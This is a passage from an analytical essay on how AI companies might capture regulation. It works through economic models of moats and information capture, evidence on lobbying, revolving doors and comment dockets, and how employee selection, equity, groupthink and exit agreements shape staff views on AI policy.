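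Suppose the rival could achieve the same safety at a cost of 4 if the rule let it use its own method. Buyers and firms would then together lose 207, and society would gain 293. The leader makes no profit from this version, so it has a reason to insist on the first one and to present it as the only safe choice. If it succeeds, the result is what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, because the public still benefits, but by 171 less than it could have.

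The details of a rule can reveal a bootlegger's influence. A Baptist who wanted less drinking on Sundays would have wanted the police to pursue illegal sellers as well as close the shops, while a bootlegger wanted only the shops closed. Similarly, someone worried about dangerous AI models would want the rule to cover every developer of them, including the company proposing it, and would accept any testing method that worked. If the company's draft restricts its competitors more than itself, or requires a product it sells, those provisions need a separate safety reason.

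### Questions to ask about a proposed rule

Most of the answers are in the text of the bill and the accounts of the companies it would affect, so an outsider can usually find them without private documents.

- Who pays, and how much in relation to revenue? A fixed cost of $20 million means little until somebody works out which competitors would have to pay it and whether any would leave. If the cost rises with sales, the comparison is between the company's cost per unit and its rivals'. The rivals that matter are the ones that could take its customers, which may be other giants and not startups.

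- Who is exempt? An exemption for small developers works against a moat, and a company that asks for one is giving up part of any gain from excluding them. An exemption for existing products or existing firms has the opposite effect. Thresholds need checking over several years, since a limit that covers five companies today may cover fifty later.

- Who already complies? If a company already does everything in the bill, the bill costs it almost nothing, and any cost to a competitor is to its advantage. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, said that it would not require many changes from what the vast majority of AI companies were already doing. This seems to be typical of the laws that pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws up to June 2026, found that modest bills which mirror industry practice became law and stricter ones failed.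 There is an innocent explanation, because lawmakers have good reason to begin with precautions that somebody has shown to be practical. The test is whether the other companies skip a precaution because it is expensive for them in particular or because they would rather not pay for it.

- Who writes the standard? A statute may say only that developers must follow recognised practice and leave the details to a committee. The companies that can spare engineers for the committee then decide much of what the rule means. Ball proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to certify developers, each with its own approach, so that no single standard binds everyone. That would make it harder for one company's method to become compulsory, though the bodies might compete for customers by being lenient, a danger his proposal tries to guard against.

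- What happens to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run? A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Ball notes that developers of open-weight models often can't monitor use, and can't guarantee that safeguards will stay in place, because people who have the model can remove them, often with little computing power. A duty to monitor every user could therefore amount to a ban on open-weight models, whatever the bill says about competition. For a company that sells access to a closed model, this would remove a competitor that gives its product away. The same facts may be a good reason for the duty if the model is dangerous enough, so the company should be able to say which capabilities justify it and at what level. It is also worth checking how far the rule follows a model after release. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA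 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes that New York's bill extended to smaller models derived from large ones, though a high threshold for computing costs limited which developers it covered.

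## Tracing influence on officials: lobbying, jobs and information

A company can gain from a rule that it did nothing to bring about. If a government raises capital requirements after a banking crisis, a bank that already holds plenty of capital gains an advantage over weaker rivals, even if nobody at the bank spoke to an official. To show that an industry caused a rule, an accuser has to find out how it reached the officials, which is usually the easier part, and then give some reason to think that they would otherwise have decided differently.

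Lobbying is the best documented route, because companies often have to register it. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent from 2022 to 2023. Industry organisations had hired 85 percent of them. In Europe, 77 percent of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023 were with the industry. These figures show whose arguments officials heard most often, but not whether the arguments worked. An official who spent the year questioning companies about a strict new rule would also record many meetings with the industry.

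### Evidence that an agency keeps to itself

In Stigler's account, an industry bargains with a political party. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) adds an agency between the legislature and the industry. The legislature relies on the agency to find out a firm's true costs, so the agency can profit by keeping quiet about them.

Suppose a legislature wants a power station that only one firm can build. The station will cost $80 million if the firm is efficient and $100 million if it is not. Only the firm knows which. To be sure of getting the station, the legislature has to offer $100 million, and an efficient firm then keeps $20 million. Now suppose engineers at the regulatory agency find proof that the cost is $80 million. If they report it, the legislature pays $80 million and the firm's extra profit disappears. The firm would therefore pay up to $20 million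 for their silence. The engineers need only say that their inquiry was inconclusive, and the legislature can't tell that they are lying.

The legislature could outbid the firm. Favours such as jobs and hospitality are usually worth less to an official than they cost the firm. If each dollar the firm spends is worth 50 cents to the engineers, its best offer is worth $10 million to them, and a reward of slightly more than that for proof of low costs would keep them honest. Alternatively, the legislature could reduce the amount at stake. Under a fixed price, the firm keeps the whole difference between the price and its cost. If the legislature instead reimburses whatever the firm spends, the firm gains little by hiding its low costs, but it also has little reason to economise. Laffont and Tirole conclude that the threat of capture pushes governments toward such weak incentives, so the public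 pays for the firm's extra spending even where every official is honest.

A working-paper version of *The politics of government decision-making* rejects the idea that regulation goes to whichever group would pay most for it. A group has more power when it wants inefficient regulation, and the paper measures inefficiency by how much less the legislature knows than the industry. The firm in the paper's example benefits from the legislature's ignorance, which an agency can easily prolong by doing nothing.

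This is a model, not evidence that any agency has behaved this way. Someone who suspects an agency of doing so has to show that it held information, such as a test result or an inspection report, that never reached the people who needed it. If the agency never had the information, the problem may be a shortage of engineers.

### Burying an agency in detail

An industry can also influence an agency by giving it too much information. When an American agency makes a rule, it normally publishes a proposal, invites written comments and has to consider them all before finishing the rule. The law sets no limit on the comments' length. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) argues that a well-funded participant can gain control of a rule by submitting so much material that dealing with it becomes a burden.

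Any technical objection the agency leaves unanswered may become grounds for a lawsuit, so its staff work through all of them and write longer, more defensive rules. Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent 1,600 hours in a single week processing comments on one rule. Groups with few experts can't keep up and drop out. Donors and journalists also lose interest as the argument becomes more technical, so these groups get less credit for staying. The agency then hears mostly from one side. Wagner argues that this can happen even if officials are determined to resist pressure and companies are not trying to manipulate anyone.

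Wagner and others studied EPA rules on hazardous air pollutants and found that industry took part in every rule and supplied more than 76 percent of the comments. Public interest representatives, including state and local regulators, took part in fewer than half and supplied about 5 percent. Between proposal and final rule, the agency made an average of more than ten changes that weakened the rule and two that strengthened it. Wagner presumes, plausibly, that industry's demands explain the weakening. But an agency that expects objections may propose a strict rule so that it has something to concede, and some of the changes may have corrected real mistakes. Someone would have to read the changes to determine why the agency made them.

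The comments may also come too late to show where influence was greatest. Wagner quotes a corporate official who spent about nine months turning the company's own operating practices into a 300-page draft regulation and gave it to the EPA before the agency had really begun work. The official recalled that "it had a tremendous impact". Comparing only the published proposal with the final rule would miss this influence, because the company's ideas were already in the proposal.

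Counting how often an agency mentions a company's comments can overstate the company's influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the times an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups, and Love thinks they did so to build a record that would survive in court.

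### Future jobs

An official who hopes to work for the industry might go easy on it. But an employer may prefer someone who has shown skill, and a tough official has more chances to show it. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a bribe requires an explicit agreement, whereas officials can learn what an industry rewards by watching what happened to their predecessors. Because there may be no agreement to find, researchers look for patterns across many decisions.

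The strongest evidence of favours comes from patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them. The patent office assigns applications to examiners within each technical unit more or less at random, so examiners couldn't have produced this result by choosing easy applications.

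Such a pattern could arise innocently if an examiner admired a firm's work, or if a firm took a liking to an examiner who happened to be generous. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested these explanations partly by checking whether examiners also favoured the neighbours of the firm that eventually hired them. They reasoned that examiners who wanted to please possible employers would do this, because job-seekers care about location and can't know which firm will have a vacancy. Grant rates were 6.2 to 11 percent higher for other firms in the same ZIP code. The favouritism was also strongest in years when firms were hiring, which an examiner's personal tastes would not explain.

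One test used the locations of the examiners' universities. Examiners who left the office tended to take jobs near where they had studied, and while still in office they had granted more patents to firms in that area. Examiners who stayed in government showed no such preference. The examiners had finished their degrees before deciding any applications, so the result can't be explained by firms hiring them out of gratitude for past patents.

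The patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, a common sign of lower quality. The study therefore provides evidence of both favouritism and harm to the public, while most accusations of capture lack evidence of both. It doesn't show that anyone struck a deal, and Tabakovic and Wollmann say that social norms could produce the same figures. They also don't recommend banning examiners from taking these jobs, because the prospect of a good job may attract talented people to the patent office and make them work harder.

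Enforcement lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, seem to behave differently. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 of them through 284 civil cases that the SEC filed between 1990 and 2007 over false accounts. About 31 percent of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers judged the lawyers' toughness by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

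Lawyers who left for firms specialising in SEC defence had been tougher than their colleagues. An increase in the new firm's specialisation from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile was associated with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent increase in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent increase in the likelihood of charges against the chief executive. There were also some signs of favours. Among lawyers who joined specialist firms, some outcomes were weaker if they had worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or if their new firm already employed many former SEC staff. The study's largest gap is the cases the SEC investigated and dropped, which it doesn't publish. A lawyer who wanted to do a future employer a favour could more safely drop a case than lose one in public.

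*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. More regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what we would expect if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. Lucca and colleagues admit the test is rather naive, since it can't rule out favours by individuals. Banks under investigation may also need people who understand the rules, however those people behaved in office.

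They prefer an explanation they call regulatory schooling, in which officials acquire knowledge that banks will later pay for. This gives officials a different bad incentive, to complicate the rules, because complexity makes their knowledge more valuable. Complicated rules also tend to suit large firms. But if officials complicated the rules to help their own careers, the industry did not cause the result, and calling it capture would blame the wrong party.

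Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, also favour the schooling explanation, that firms hire former regulators for their expertise. They studied executives at financial firms from 2001 to 2015 and found that a firm's share price rose by an average of 0.6 percent, relative to its industry, when it announced that it had hired a former regulator. Investors might have expected either favours or competence. In the next quarter, however, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5 percent of its average. No such fall followed when the new executive came from an agency that did not regulate the firm. Shive and Forster found little evidence of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years before and after the hire. Because they could see only public enforcement, they conclude only that any trading of jobs for favours is not flagrant.

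The patent and SEC results may differ because the employers valued different things in the people they hired. A patent examiner makes many small decisions that supervisors mostly approve without a close look, and a law firm's clients benefit directly from each generous one. An SEC lawyer works in open court, where winning a hard case shows employers the lawyer's ability. This explanation is conjecture, but it fits the weaker enforcement in Washington, where contacts probably count for more. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) also stresses that the effects vary by agency. Before applying the patent findings to an AI regulator, an accuser would need to ask how visible its decisions are and what its staff could offer future employers.

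Former officials can also be useful for their contacts, even if they did no favours in office. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt it from requirements of the EU's AI Act. The best evidence in such a case would be whom the former official met after leaving government and what changed afterward, and earlier decisions in office would be little help.

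### A shared outlook

Officials may favour an industry without expecting anything in return. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar Kwak (2013) argued that officials are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people in their social circle, or people whose wealth or intellect they admire. A former banker at a regulatory agency may still think like a banker. An official who plays golf with executives regularly hears their side, and a legislator may defer to an engineer on matters that have little to do with engineering.

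ProMarket quotes Kwak's view that regulators, being human, decide for reasons other than "their material self-interest or their consciously held policy beliefs". This makes cultural capture hard to prove. In a blog post about the chapter, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), Kwak recalled that the hard part was distinguishing cultural capture from ordinary ideology. Officials may side with industry because voters chose a government that does, as with mine safety enforcement under Republican administrations.

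One ProMarket contributor found that none of the lawyers identified as working in the SEC's enforcement division in 2015 had left to represent shareholders who sue companies, although the agency has long described such lawsuits as an essential supplement to its own work. None of the division's senior or middle managers in January 2020 had come from that side either. The lawyers may identify with corporate defence firms and look down on those who sue, or the defence firms may pay more or want different skills. The pattern also doesn't show that any case suffered. Using a smaller set of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in results between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and their colleagues. That counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which officials go easy on their former profession.

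A better test would compare how an agency responds to the same argument from different groups. If it accepted a claim about costs from a bank after rejecting the same claim, with the same evidence, from a consumer group, ideology would not explain the difference. Such cases are rare. Observers can more often compare what an official said before and after years of close contact with an industry, but officials also change their minds because they learn something.

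### What insiders said about AI policy in early 2024

Dickinson argues that lawmaking for fast-moving technology is slow, driven by interest groups and prone to capture by the best-organised groups, which in this field are the largest technology companies. With AI, this could happen through the channels already described. When a product changes every few months, an agency's knowledge soon goes out of date and it has to ask the companies again. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a company gains more from an agency's silence when the gap in knowledge is wider. Rich companies can also afford the long submissions that worry Wagner and the salaries that attract officials. These are reasons to watch for capture, but they don't show that it has happened.

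Wei and colleagues looked for more direct evidence. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who was then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Before the interviews they drew up a list of ways industry can influence policy, and the final version has 15 entries.

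| Type of influence | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings; procedural obstruction, such as stalling a committee |
| Incentives | Donations, gifts and bribes; private threats; the revolving door |
| Information | Agenda-setting; information management, such as withholding or selecting facts; information overload |
| Culture | Group identity; relationship networks; status |
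| Indirect influence | Pressure that reaches officials through academics, private auditors and standards bodies, public relations, or the media (four mechanisms) |

Experts named agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews and advocacy in 13. Agenda-setting means steering which problems and solutions officials think about. Interviewees described companies warning that regulation would make America lose a race with China, or offering their own safety practices as the natural model for a law. Experts raised information management in nine interviews, for example the lack of public detail about how OpenAI built its GPT-4 model. Seven experts worried about status, including politicians' wish to be seen with a "cool tech CEO". Only one mentioned information overload, and nobody suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry the way Kwak describes for finance.

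Most interviewees feared corrosive capture, in which industry influence leads to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors. One of them said that companies were not yet seeking regulatory moats because they had not yet turned their technology into a successful business, a reason that will no longer apply once they do. Another thought that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. The low estimates of what it would cost to comply with New York's RAISE Act fit that view, at least for companies trying to compete at the frontier.

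Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was captured at the time, and Wei and colleagues warn against saying it was. There was little policy to capture, since the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were not yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. The experts also named 14 goals that regulation should serve, so they would have disagreed about what counted as a departure from the public interest.

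Interviews like these are good for finding leads. A congressional staffer knows who came to the office and what they asked for, which may not be in any public record. But 15 mentions out of 17 don't show that agenda-setting is the most powerful channel. The interviewers showed people a list of mechanisms before asking which mattered, and they didn't interview company staff, the people most likely to offer innocent explanations. Most importantly, the experts could describe what companies were trying to do much better than what officials would have done otherwise.

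### Comments on AI regulation up to 2026

Tran and colleagues, at the University of Washington, used documents instead. They collected 40 federal dockets on AI from 10 agencies. A docket is the public file on a proposed rule or a request for information. After removing comments shorter than two pages, near-copies from mass campaigns and files without readable text, they had 2,664 comments. A language model extracted every source the comments cited, and the researchers checked its work against comments they had labelled by hand. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for the length of each comment and for repeated comments by the same organisation.

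Earlier research had warned that companies could gain control of AI rules by flooding agencies with technical information. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in what the comments cited. Comments from governments, universities, advocacy groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations relied more on laws and government documents than the companies they represent did, which suggests that companies may leave the legal argument to their associations.

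Companies also did not cite their own work unusually often. More than half of all commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55 percent of these self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, though, 64 percent of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

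Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone give industry control over what AI regulators know. Their evidence on citations supports this conclusion. Businesses wrote 709 of the comments, about 27 percent, which is also far below the 76 percent that industry supplied for the air pollution rules Wagner studied, although Wagner's figure included trade associations. But Wagner was worried about sheer volume, which an analysis that adjusts for length can't detect. The comments also can't show what companies told officials before the agency opened the docket. Because many of the dockets had not led to regulation, the researchers could not test whether the comments changed anything.

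The researchers also call advocacy groups "honest brokers", a term for experts who widen the choices open to a decision-maker, because these groups cite many kinds of source. This label is premature because the researchers did not examine how commenters used their sources, and a group can cite fifty papers that all support its own position.

### The records to collect

Suppose the first draft of an AI rule requires developers to let outside auditors test their models, and the final rule lets developers do the testing themselves. The developers gained from the change. To find out whether they caused it, an observer should first compare the successive drafts, which show when the wording changed and how. If the new clause repeats a sentence from a company's submission, the company probably supplied it. The officials may still have adopted it because it was the better idea, so the observer should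 next look for the reason they gave at the time.

Meeting logs show who had an opportunity to persuade officials. Influence is more likely if a developer met with them the week before a rule changed, while a meeting after the change can't have affected it. The log should also show whether officials met with auditors and consumer groups. An empty log proves little unless the law requires officials to record every contact, since dinners and phone calls often go unrecorded.

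The comment file shows who publicly asked for the change. The developers' influence is a better explanation if only they asked for it than if universities and the auditors themselves said that outside testing was not yet practical. The developers' failed requests also matter, because a company that won one request out of twenty has less control over the agency than its one success would suggest. Freedom of information laws or a court case may reveal the agency's internal advice. If its own engineers found that developers' tests missed serious faults, and the people who approved the rule never received that finding, the case begins to resemble the one in Laffont and Tirole's model.

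Job histories are weak evidence about a single decision. If the official who rewrote the clause joined a developer a year later, that is a reason to examine the official's other work. An observer could follow Tabakovic and Wollmann's method and compare how the official treated the future employer with how the official treated other companies, and with how colleagues treated that employer. With a million patent applications, this comparison can reveal a small bias. An AI agency that has made a dozen decisions provides far too little data for it, so an observer would have to rely mainly on the drafts and the reasons officials gave for changing them.

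## Tracing influence through employees and company culture

In the auditing rule example, the developers' engineers may have sincerely believed that outside testing was impractical when they told officials so. An official who questioned them would have found them honest and well informed, and probably more persuasive than a lobbyist. To judge whether the company influenced the rule, an observer also has to ask how the engineers came to that opinion.

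A company influences what its staff believe through who it hires, who leaves, and the stock it pays them. Colleagues also put pressure on one another, and contracts limit what employees may say outside the company. Employees' opinions reach policy when they brief officials, talk to journalists, take government jobs or give money to advocacy groups. But staff also know things about their products that outsiders don't, so a view most of them hold may be correct.

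### Who joins and who leaves

People who think that nobody should build advanced AI rarely apply for jobs building it, and those who change their minds after joining tend to leave. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, half of whom think its next product is too dangerous to release. Each year 30 percent of the worried half leave, compared with 10 percent of the others, and the company hires nobody. After three years about 172 worried employees and 364 others remain, so the worried share has fallen from 50 percent to 32 percent. An official who visits then will find a more confident workforce, even though nobody has changed their mind.

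Hiring can have the same effect. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) cites Eric Van den Steen's theory that managers with a strong vision attract employees who already share it, partly because people who agree are easier to coordinate. This selection is probably strongest in policy departments, since few people want to spend their careers arguing for positions they reject.

Selection can also make a workforce more worried than the public. A company that talks constantly about catastrophe will attract people who fear one. Its staff may then sincerely support strict rules, including rules that happen to hurt competitors. An observer therefore can't count the shared view of a thousand employees as a thousand independent opinions, whether they favor strict rules or oppose them.

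### Pay in shares

If a new law cuts a company's value by a tenth, an employee with $2 million in shares loses $200,000, even though their salary stays the same. That employee has a reason to hope the law is unnecessary, and hope can affect how carefully someone checks an argument. If the law would instead keep out competitors, the employee has a reason to find it wise.

Employees' shares in AI companies can be worth a lot. Reuters reported in October 2025 that current and former OpenAI employees had sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. A 0.001% stake was then worth about $17.5 million.

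A stock market listing can also weaken employees' financial tie to the company. Once they can sell their shares and invest elsewhere, they depend less on its success and risk less by criticising it. Shares that they have not yet earned, or may not yet sell, still tie them to it. An employee's total wealth therefore matters less than how much of it they would lose if they spoke out or the company failed.

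### How denial spreads through a group

Bénabou built a mathematical model of how an organisation can ignore bad news that all its members have seen. In the model, everyone works on a joint project and receives the same signal about its prospects. After a bad signal, each person can accept the news and stop, or explain it away and carry on. People care about the final outcome, but they also feel hope or dread while they wait for it. Explaining the news away preserves hope but leads to a worse decision.

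Suppose that if everyone carries on, each employee gains 10 from a good project and loses 10 from a bad one. Of that loss, 2 comes from the employee's own work and 8 from colleagues' work. Carrying on also takes effort worth 1. Such projects turn out well 80 percent of the time, and an employee's feelings beforehand are worth a quarter of the outcome they expect. The table shows how an employee fares after bad news, counting both feelings and results but not the effort of suppressing the news.

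| | Employee accepts the news | Employee ignores the news |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues accept it | 0 | −0.5 |
| Colleagues ignore it | −10 | −9.5 |

If colleagues accept the news, they stop work. An employee who ignored it would then lose 3 from effort and damage and gain only 2.5 from hope, so stopping is better for that employee too.

If colleagues ignore the news, the employee loses 8 whatever he or she does. An employee who faces the news also feels dread worth 2, for a total of −10. One who also ignores it loses 11 in all but enjoys hope worth 1.5, for a slightly better total of −9.5. The hope is weaker here because people in a company that always explains away bad news can't fully trust their own optimism, and they expect an average result of 6 rather than 10.

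The same company could therefore settle into either habit, though its employees are much better off if they all face the facts. Let q be the chance of a good project, θ_H and θ_L its value in good and bad conditions, and 1 − α the share of each person's result that depends on colleagues. Bénabou shows that both habits can sustain themselves, for some strength of feeling, if

(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L).

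In the example, the left side is 4 and the right side is 8. The condition would fail if colleagues accounted for less than 40 percent of each person's result. So denial spreads most easily where people share a fate and have few ways to leave.

Denial does not spread when other people's optimism is useful. Suppose a product has lost some of its appeal but still sells at a profit. Salespeople who refuse to be discouraged bring in money for everyone, which softens the bad news and makes it easier for their colleagues to face. In the model, this happens whenever θ_L is positive. A company's cheerfulness can therefore be good for morale while it sells a modest product, but become dangerous once a mistake could ruin everyone.

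Influence inside a company also runs mostly downward. Employees can lose their jobs because of a chief executive's mistake, while an overconfident employee does the chief executive little harm. If this difference is large enough, employees in the model adopt their leader's realism or denial, and the leader hardly responds to theirs. Even hundreds of employees agreeing with the chief executive may then add little evidence to what the chief executive said.

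Bénabou points to companies whose staff lost their own money. Employees of the energy company Enron kept an average of 58 percent of their pension portfolios in its shares, although they could have sold at almost any time. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns held 30 percent of its stock until the last day. These people were probably not lying about their confidence. But loyalty or inattention could also explain why they held on, and Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm.

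In one respect, the model fits AI companies better than most businesses, because resigning does not protect an employee from an accident that harms everyone. An employee who leaves a bank before it fails, by contrast, escapes much of the damage. But many employees of AI companies talk openly about catastrophe, which hardly looks like denial. If they are protecting a comforting belief, it is more likely the belief that their own company is the safest one to build the technology, or that the rules it prefers would be enough. An observer should test those beliefs separately from the belief that AI is dangerous.

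### How arguing for a position changes beliefs

Much of a policy department's work is arguing for the company's position. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) tested whether arguing for a position changes what people believe. The experiment involved 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating competitions between 2019 and 2021. The organisers randomly assigned each debater to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting the EU's freedom of movement. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare.

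Just before each debate, the researchers asked the debaters how likely certain factual statements were to be true. Each statement, if true, would help one side. The researchers also asked how likely the proposing side was to win most of the parallel debates in other rooms, which measured confidence in the case itself, separate from the speaker's own skill. Accurate answers improved a debater's chance of a cash prize. In a baseline survey, before sides were assigned, the two groups had held the same factual beliefs on average.

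After 15 minutes of preparation, the groups differed by 7.2 percentage points in how likely they thought it was that facts favouring the motion were true, and by 5.9 points in their confidence that its supporters would win. These gaps are modest, at 0.26 and 0.23 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the average effect in comparable laboratory studies. Debaters also divided money between charities, one of which was connected with the motion. The side they had to argue made no significant difference to their gifts before the debate, so their view of the facts had changed more than their willingness to support a cause with money.

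Hearing the other side did not undo the effect. After an hour of debate, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 5 points, and the gap in confidence had grown to about 8. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 did not detectably change the factual beliefs. More experienced debaters were less biased about facts but just as biased about the strength of their side. The bias seems to arise partly because debaters spent their preparation time finding arguments for their own side and then didn't allow for how one-sided their search had been. Schwardmann and colleagues also found that debaters scored higher when their beliefs matched the side they had to argue, so believing the case has a practical benefit.

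A company lobbyist may spend years on one side, rather than minutes, and has a job and perhaps shares at stake. The effect could be much larger, or the lobbyist could learn to discount it, and the experiment doesn't show which. It does show that randomly assigning intelligent people to a side, without paying them to believe it, is enough to shift their view of the facts. If a company's policy staff sincerely say that a bill would be unworkable, an observer should ask whether they thought so before the company took a position.

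### Pressure from employers and colleagues

Employers also ask their workers to take part in politics. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez surveyed American workers and managers for *How Employers Recruit Their Workers into Politics* (2016) and found that employers had contacted roughly one in four workers about politics. Employers had more success when they warned of job losses and when they could monitor what workers did. Some of this contact is harmless, such as a reminder to vote, and workers may agree with a warning because a proposed law does threaten their jobs. But a legislator who receives a thousand letters from a company's employees can't tell from the letters how many of them would have written without being asked.

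AI researchers should be harder to frighten than most workers, because other companies want to hire them. Pressure from colleagues may matter more than fear of their employer. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within days. Some of those who signed were surely loyal to Altman or thought that the board had explained itself badly. Others may have been thinking of their shares, because the crisis had endangered a planned sale of them. Refusing also takes some courage once most of a team has signed. We can't separate these motives by counting signatures, but the episode does show that employees can use their power to protect a chief executive from a board with a duty to restrain the company.

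### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that limited what they could say. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a Vox report that the terms forbade former staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives or admitting that the agreement existed. The exit papers also allowed the company to cancel vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights the employee had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year over safety concerns, refused to sign although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

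After Vox published its report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have existed, and that he had not known about it. Leaked documents soon cast doubt on the last claim. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, they showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms, though his signature doesn't prove that he read them. In a court declaration described by Fortune (2025), the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov said that Altman had directly lied to employees about the matter. Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason for some caution.

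On 23 May 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from their promise not to criticise it and would drop the clause from future exit papers. The promise stayed in force where OpenAI had made the same promise in return. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that in July, lawyers for anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators.

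No one has shown that these agreements changed a particular law, but they made former employees' silence uninformative. A legislator who noticed in 2023 that few former employees criticised OpenAI might have concluded that they had few complaints, when some of them stood to lose a fortune if they criticised the company. OpenAI apparently never cancelled any equity, but this is a weaker defence than it sounds, because it would not have needed to if the threat kept people quiet.

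### Staff money and former staff outside the company

Employees also bring their wealth and opinions to the organisations that advise governments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. Some of this money will probably go to groups that study AI safety and propose rules for it.

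People who give away most of their wealth are unlikely to be lobbying to become richer, but their donations affect which groups grow, and they will naturally prefer groups whose view of the problem seems sensible to them. A group that thinks frontier companies should not exist may get less from those companies' employees than one that wants the companies to test their models carefully. The donors' outlook can then become more common in policy debates even if no recipient changes what it writes. A group that keeps donated shares instead of selling them at once also gains directly when the company does well.

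Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that many safety research organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and get free access to the companies' models. Critics cite these ties as a reason to distrust the organisations. The ties also have an ordinary explanation, since few people outside the companies have trained or tested the largest models, and researchers can't study a model without access to it.

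Governments face the same shortage of experts. Paul Christiano, who once led research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, left the company in 2021 and became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. This career history is not evidence that he favoured OpenAI. American conflict-of-interest law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect shares they own, but it does not address the shared outlook that Kwak describes. As with the patent examiners, it helps to compare how former employees treat their old company and its rivals, and to check whether they support rules the company opposes.

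### Employees who restrain their employers

The same staff can stop a company from doing what its executives want. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military. Google decided not to renew it and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The employees won because Google needed them more than it needed the contract, but Google dropped the weapons pledge in 2025.

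In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter calling for a "right to warn" the public. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections* counts 11 signatories from OpenAI and two who had worked at Google DeepMind. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They wanted ways to report concerns anonymously to boards, regulators and independent organisations, and said some of them feared retaliation. California's SB 53 later protected staff who report specific and substantial dangers to public health or safety, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The law met part of the letter's demand, but that alone doesn't show the letter caused it.

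Staff have also influenced a company's politics directly. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages about a dispute in which OpenAI employees prevailed over the president, Greg Brockman. Such messages are better evidence than a public letter because they can show what management wanted before staff objected.

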